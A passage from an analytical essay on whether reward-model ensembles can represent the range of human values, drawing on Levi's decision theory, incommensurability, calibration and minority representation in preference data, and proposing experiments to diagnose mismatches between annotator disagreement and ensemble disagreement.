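The best defence of the premise is that the problem is a shortage of data, not a flaw in principle. Repeat votes can measure lasting disagreement. The same paper proves that an option to abstain measures how many people have no strict preference, and that a researcher needs both. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a related argument by Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend asking people to rank three responses instead of comparing two when subgroups differ. But the simulations in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* used 512 ordinary votes per pair, plus up to 64 repeat pairs and 64 votes with the option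 to abstain. No preference dataset has nearly that many votes per pair, so researchers would have to pool similar pairs.

There is also some evidence that people stand by contested choices. Chew and colleagues found that annotators' odds of later rejecting their own answer were about a third lower on language-inference items with more than one defensible label than on other items. This supports the premise only weakly, because the study had four annotators and used a different task.

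### When one person cannot rank two responses

A 50:50 vote can also arise among people who have the same values. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) discusses Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even if he knew exactly what each choice would lead to, he might find neither better. Making one option slightly more attractive wouldn't settle the matter, so the options are not equally good either. Wang calls such options incommensurable.

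Ruth Chang, another philosopher, argues that options like these can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. An admissible set can't distinguish parity from incomparability, because in both cases its members disagree and the pair stays unranked. This doesn't matter if the only question is which response dominates, but it leaves open what a system should do next. Chang favours handing such choices to a person.

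People's votes can split even when they agree with each other. Wang imagines ethics experts who are all completely certain that no single exact weighting of their values is correct. If an interface forces each of them to choose, they may still split evenly, and it would be a mistake to read that split as disagreement between two camps.

Wang's proposed remedy is an ensemble of reward models that share the same objectives but weight them slightly differently. The system has a preference only when all the models agree. Each model represents a permissible way of weighing one agent's objectives. The models need not match vote shares, because admitting them depends on a judgment about the weights, which someone still has to make. Wang leaves open whether the design is technically feasible.

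Decision theorists use the small improvement described above as a test for incommensurability. Combined with repeat votes, it could help to show what lies behind an even split. After a first vote, researchers would fix a minor flaw in response A and ask again. In the ideal case, the results would be:

| What lies behind the 50:50 vote | The same person, asked again about the original pair | The vote after a slight improvement to A |
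|---|---|---|
| Everyone finds A and B equally good | Often chooses differently | Nearly everyone chooses A |
| Two groups have firm, opposite preferences | Chooses the same response | Stays near 50:50 |
| Nobody can rank A and B | Often chooses differently | Stays near 50:50 |

People who are unsure which response is more accurate would also produce the pattern in the last row. Wang argues that choices alone can't separate this kind of uncertainty from incommensurability. A button marked "cannot compare" would help only if annotators could tell the two apart, and Wang doubts this is feasible with large numbers of people.

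### Equal vote shares can hide different values

Now grant that every vote expresses a firm preference. Matching the shares still doesn't mean that the ensemble contains those preferences, as two invented populations show:

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking held by half the people | A > B > C | B > A > C |
| Ranking held by the other half | C > B > A | C > A > B |
| Vote on every pair | 50:50 | 50:50 |
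| Undominated responses | A, B and C | A, B and C |
| Responses that someone ranks first | A and C | B and C |

An ensemble of two equally weighted members with the rankings of population 2 is perfectly calibrated to population 1, but neither member's ranking matches that of anyone in population 1. If a developer trained a language model on each member and showed users from population 1 each model's top-ranked option, they would see B and C. None of them likes B best, and the half who like A best would not see it.

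A defender of the premise can reasonably reply that one response dominates another in a population exactly when 100% of people prefer it. An ensemble that matches the share of people preferring each response in every pair therefore has the same dominance relation as the population. If only dominance matters, it makes no difference whose rankings the ensemble's members hold.

Some decision theorists accept any option that no other option dominates. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, is stricter and requires that at least one permissible value function rank the option first. When the value functions are expected utilities, he calls such an option E-admissible. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* gives the definition for a set of probabilities combined with a set of utilities. In population 1, all three responses are undominated, but going by the two rankings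 alone, only A and C are E-admissible.

In Levi's example, one bet pays $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false. A second bet pays $55 if the hypothesis is false and loses $45 if it is true. Refusing both pays nothing. Every probability for the hypothesis is permissible. Whatever the probability, at least one bet has a positive expected value, so refusing is never best. If the bets instead pay $45 and lose $55, refusing is best whenever the probability is between 45% and 55%. No option dominates another in either version, so a rule that considers only dominance treats the two versions alike. Levi thinks this rule discards relevant information.

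With only two responses, the distinction disappears: if neither dominates, each is some member's favourite (leaving ties aside). It becomes important when a system chooses among many responses. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, give an example with a range of probabilities. Treating the two ends of that range as ensemble members gives these scores:

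| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| G | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| H | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Dominance rules out none of the three responses, whereas E-admissibility rules out H. Worst-case optimization, which developers already use with reward-model ensembles, picks H because its lowest score is higher than the lowest score of either other response. Two ensembles with the same vote shares, or even the same members, could therefore lead to different responses if developers apply different rules.

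No weighted average of the two members puts H first, though H might look like a sensible compromise, because every such average gives F or G at least 0.5. If both members gave H a score of 0.6, an equal average would put it first, and a developer who admits averages of the members as value functions should then accept it. Response B in population 1, which everyone ranks second, could be a compromise of this kind if people find it nearly as good as their favourite, but not if they find it nearly as bad as their least favourite. Votes don't record which is the case.

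The time people take to choose might show how strongly they prefer an option. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that choices combined with response times can identify the average preference of a mixed, anonymous group, which choices alone cannot. That average would show whether B beats A once strength of preference counts. The result assumes that people accumulate evidence until they reach a threshold, and that everyone has the same threshold, which may be false in practice, according to the paper.

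Finding out which rankings people hold is easier. Researchers could ask each annotator to compare A with B and B with C, and keep the two answers together. The paired answers would distinguish the two populations, because everyone in population 1 who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, while nobody in population 2 holds both preferences. Researchers could also ask each annotator for a favourite among the three.

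### Membership without weights

An admissible set has no weights, so a 90:10 split among annotators rules out dominance just as a 50:50 split does. Matching the proportions is therefore a stricter test than admissibility requires. On a 90:10 pair, an evenly split ensemble correctly leaves the options unranked but has a squared error of 0.16. An ensemble that unanimously favors the majority's choice wrongly treats it as dominant but has a squared error of only 0.01, so choosing the ensemble with the lower calibration error would mean choosing the wrong one.

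Ignoring the weights can protect minorities. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* gives an example in which 90% of users slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. The majority values the offensive response at 1 and the alternative at 0.5, while the minority values them at −10 and 0.5. The offensive response has the lower average value, −0.1 against 0.5, but standard training on pooled votes still favours it. An admissible set with one member for each group leaves the two responses unranked. It would also leave them unranked if the minority were only mildly annoyed, so it treats trivial objections the same as serious ones.

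This protection works only if at least one ensemble member represents the minority's view. Suppose each of eight members copies a randomly chosen person, as in the proof by Halpern and colleagues that small ensembles can be well calibrated. The chance that none of them represents a view held by 5% of people is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. An ensemble needs 59 members to have a 95% chance of including that view, and 299 to have the same chance of including a view held by 1%.

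In the ensembles that Halpern and colleagues trained, each new member is fitted to the errors that remain, so it could in principle capture a minority view that a random draw would miss. But training gains little from this, because on a pair where only this 5% dissents, adding a member with exactly the right weight lowers the squared error by 0.0025. The dissent may also be missing from the training votes, since there is an 81% chance that none of a pair's four annotators holds a view shared by 5% of people.

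A larger ensemble has the opposite problem. If each member has an independent 2% chance of misranking a pair on which everyone agrees, eight members will fail to be unanimous on 15% of such pairs, and 59 members on 70%. An ensemble large enough to include small minorities would then leave most pairs unranked, even when everyone agrees on them.

Relaxing the rule to ignore up to three dissenting members as errors would usually exclude a 5% minority view too, since such a view has about three of the 59 members on average. It would also reintroduce weights, because the developer would decide how many dissenters count.

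A more suitable test for an admissible set would therefore have two parts. The first would check whether each ranking held by a lasting group of people matches the ranking given by at least one member of the set. The second would check that members rank the right response higher on pairs where people agree. The second part is necessary because a set containing every possible ranking would pass the first.

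### Removing unpopular members

Under the outlier theorem, a developer can remove members that often disagree with people and still keep the ensemble fairly well calibrated. For an admissible set, this can be a mistake. Suppose the 90:10 split over the offensive response is typical of every pair. The minority's member then counts as an outlier at β = 3, which the theorem permits. Removing it raises the error only from zero to 0.01, but the offensive response then dominates.

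Halpern and colleagues want such a tool to exclude reward functions that give high reward to behaviour most annotators would strongly reject. They also prefer small ensembles, partly on ethical grounds, because extreme personalisation can reinforce biases and create echo chambers.

The case for removing members is stronger under a unanimity rule than under a vote-counting rule. A member with a weight of 5% can shift a vote share by at most five points, but under unanimity it can block every ranking on which the others agree. If a training fault had reversed one member's scores, the set would rank almost nothing. Removing members is therefore a useful safeguard against faulty ones, but unpopularity is a poor way to find them, because a reversed reward model and a thoughtful minority can have the same disagreement score.

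A developer could instead check whether the suspect member predicts any annotator's held-out votes. If it predicts nobody's, it probably reflects a training error or a correction for other members. If it predicts some annotators' votes, the developer has to judge their view on its merits. Wrongly removing a member can only add rankings, and wrongly keeping one can only take rankings away.

### Values that people hold and values that are acceptable

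If some annotators consistently preferred replies that demean a particular group, repeat votes would confirm the preference and an ensemble could reproduce it exactly, but neither would make it an acceptable basis for ranking responses. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* likewise says that lasting disagreement may reflect legitimate differences in values or a nuisance such as different grading standards, and that the statistics don't show which.

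Stable disagreement can also come from differences in knowledge. Chew and colleagues point out that specialists might cluster in one group of annotators and novices in another. If the novices consistently prefer a confident but wrong answer to a mathematics question, their votes will look like an expression of minority values. Giving the novices their own ensemble member would then stop the correct answer from dominating.

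The most persuasive defence of the third premise is that developers have no special right to decide whose values count, so perhaps they should presume that any stable value is admissible and exclude one only for reasons they can state publicly. This argument works well for preferences about length, format and technical depth, which account for much of the disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

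It works less well for dangerous requests. If 5% of people want an assistant to help someone make a weapon, then refusing no longer dominates helping. A developer who wants refusal to count as better must either leave those people's value function out of the set or impose refusal as a separate rule. Both require a moral judgment that can't be derived from vote shares.

In Levi's framework, too, someone has to make such judgments. A value function is permissible for an agent who has not ruled it out, regardless of how many people hold it. In *Hard Choices* (1986), Levi argues that an agent whose values conflict can rationally choose an admissible option without first resolving the conflict into a single ranking. Votes can show which values people have, and may give the agent reasons to take a neglected one seriously, but the agent still has to decide which to rule out.

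A match is therefore not sufficient for admissibility, and Wang's experts show that it isn't necessary either. If they all followed the same convention when forced to choose, they would vote unanimously, but the right admissible set would still contain several weightings that disagree.

### Diagnosing a mismatch

*False dominance* occurs when people disagree but all the ensemble members agree. If 65% of people prefer a long answer about necklaces and every member scores it higher, the ensemble treats the long answer as simply better. Ordinary training tends toward this result as data grows, because every member learns the same margin. Before calling it a fault, researchers should find out whether the 35% would choose the short answer again. If they wouldn't, the ensemble's unanimity may be correct.

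The opposite mismatch occurs when reward models disagree because of uncertainty about what annotators prefer, and the disagreement looks like incomparability. All 22 annotators preferred the same summary of the Reddit post about the relationship with a married man, but five of ten reward models might still prefer the other. A system that permits any undominated response could then choose the summary that every annotator rejected. This would be a minor failure for a summary, but the system could choose dangerous medical advice in the same way.

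A mismatch is easiest to miss when people and ensemble members split at the same rate but often on different pairs. Suppose each group splits on 400 of 1,000 pairs. If the splits are unrelated, they overlap on about 160 pairs. The ensemble leaves 40% of pairs unranked, the same share that divides people, but it ranks about 240 pairs that divide people and fails to rank about 240 others on which people agree.

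Four experiments would help to explain these results:

| Experiment | People split, members agree | Members split, people agree | Both split, on different pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training data of the same kind | Members usually stay unanimous, so lack of data is not the cause | The split fades if members lacked data; if it persists, suspect the training method | The members' splits fade, leaving mostly false dominance |
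| More raters per pair | Whether the dissent is more than a stray vote | Whether the agreement extends beyond a small panel | Whether noisy vote counts hid a real overlap |
| Repeat labels from the same people | Whether the dissenters keep their view | Little, if a large panel is already unanimous | Whether the overlap improves when only lasting disagreements count |
| Members trained on different annotators | Whether pooling the votes hid the minority | Whether the split is larger than random training differences produce | Whether the members' splits move to the pairs that divide people |

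Training members on different annotators is the most informative of these, but it needs a control. An annotator in MultiPref labelled about 225 pairs, and reward models trained on so few votes will differ a good deal by chance. Researchers could train a second ensemble on the same sets of pairs, replacing each vote with one from another annotator who labelled that pair. Each control member would be trained on the same pairs and the same number of votes as its counterpart, but its votes would not reflect one person's consistent point of view.

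Suppose the variance between members' predicted probabilities is 0.06 when each member learns from one person, and 0.02 in the control. The difference of 0.04 estimates how much of the variance comes from differences between people. If both ensembles have a variance of 0.06, we can't infer anything about values from the spread. 225 votes may be too few to train a useful reward model, in which case a shared network with one output head per annotator would be a better starting point for both ensembles.

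Collecting more votes on the test pairs makes the measure of annotator disagreement more accurate but leaves the ensemble unchanged, while adding training data changes the ensemble. An experiment that did both at once could improve the match without showing how much each change contributed.

### Ensembles that only flag ignorance

Most reward-model ensembles are meant only to show where the reward model may be wrong. Levi's distinction between imprecise and indeterminate probabilities fits the difference between such an ensemble and an admissible set. Someone with an imprecise probability is committed to a single value but can't say exactly what it is, while someone with an indeterminate probability accepts several values as permissible and may know that they do. The ensemble is imprecise in this sense because its members are competing estimates of one reward function, whereas an admissible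 set is indeterminate.

If 10,000 votes show that 65% of people prefer a long answer to a short one, then ten ensemble members that all predict 65% are correct. If the members instead split 65:35, a developer who used their disagreement to choose pairs for labelling would needlessly keep requesting labels for a preference that was already well measured.

Such an ensemble should instead be tested on whether its spread is larger where its predictions are further from the true vote shares, grows on unfamiliar kinds of response, and shrinks when relevant training data is added. Gleave and Irving found a correlation of at most 0.36 between variance and error, which is evidence that their ensembles measure epistemic uncertainty poorly, whereas a low correlation between variance and human disagreement would not be.

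A developer who wants to represent both ignorance and values could design the ensemble to keep them separate. In Levi's framework, each permissible probability combines with each permissible utility. By analogy, the developer could define five value profiles, from five groups of annotators or five weightings of the objectives, and train four reward models for each with different seeds and resampled data. Suppose all four models prefer A in three profiles and B in the other two. The disagreement then follows the profiles, and more data of the same kind is unlikely to remove it. If the four models within a profile disagree, the developer doesn't yet know what that profile implies for the pair, and should collect more labels before treating the pair as unranked.
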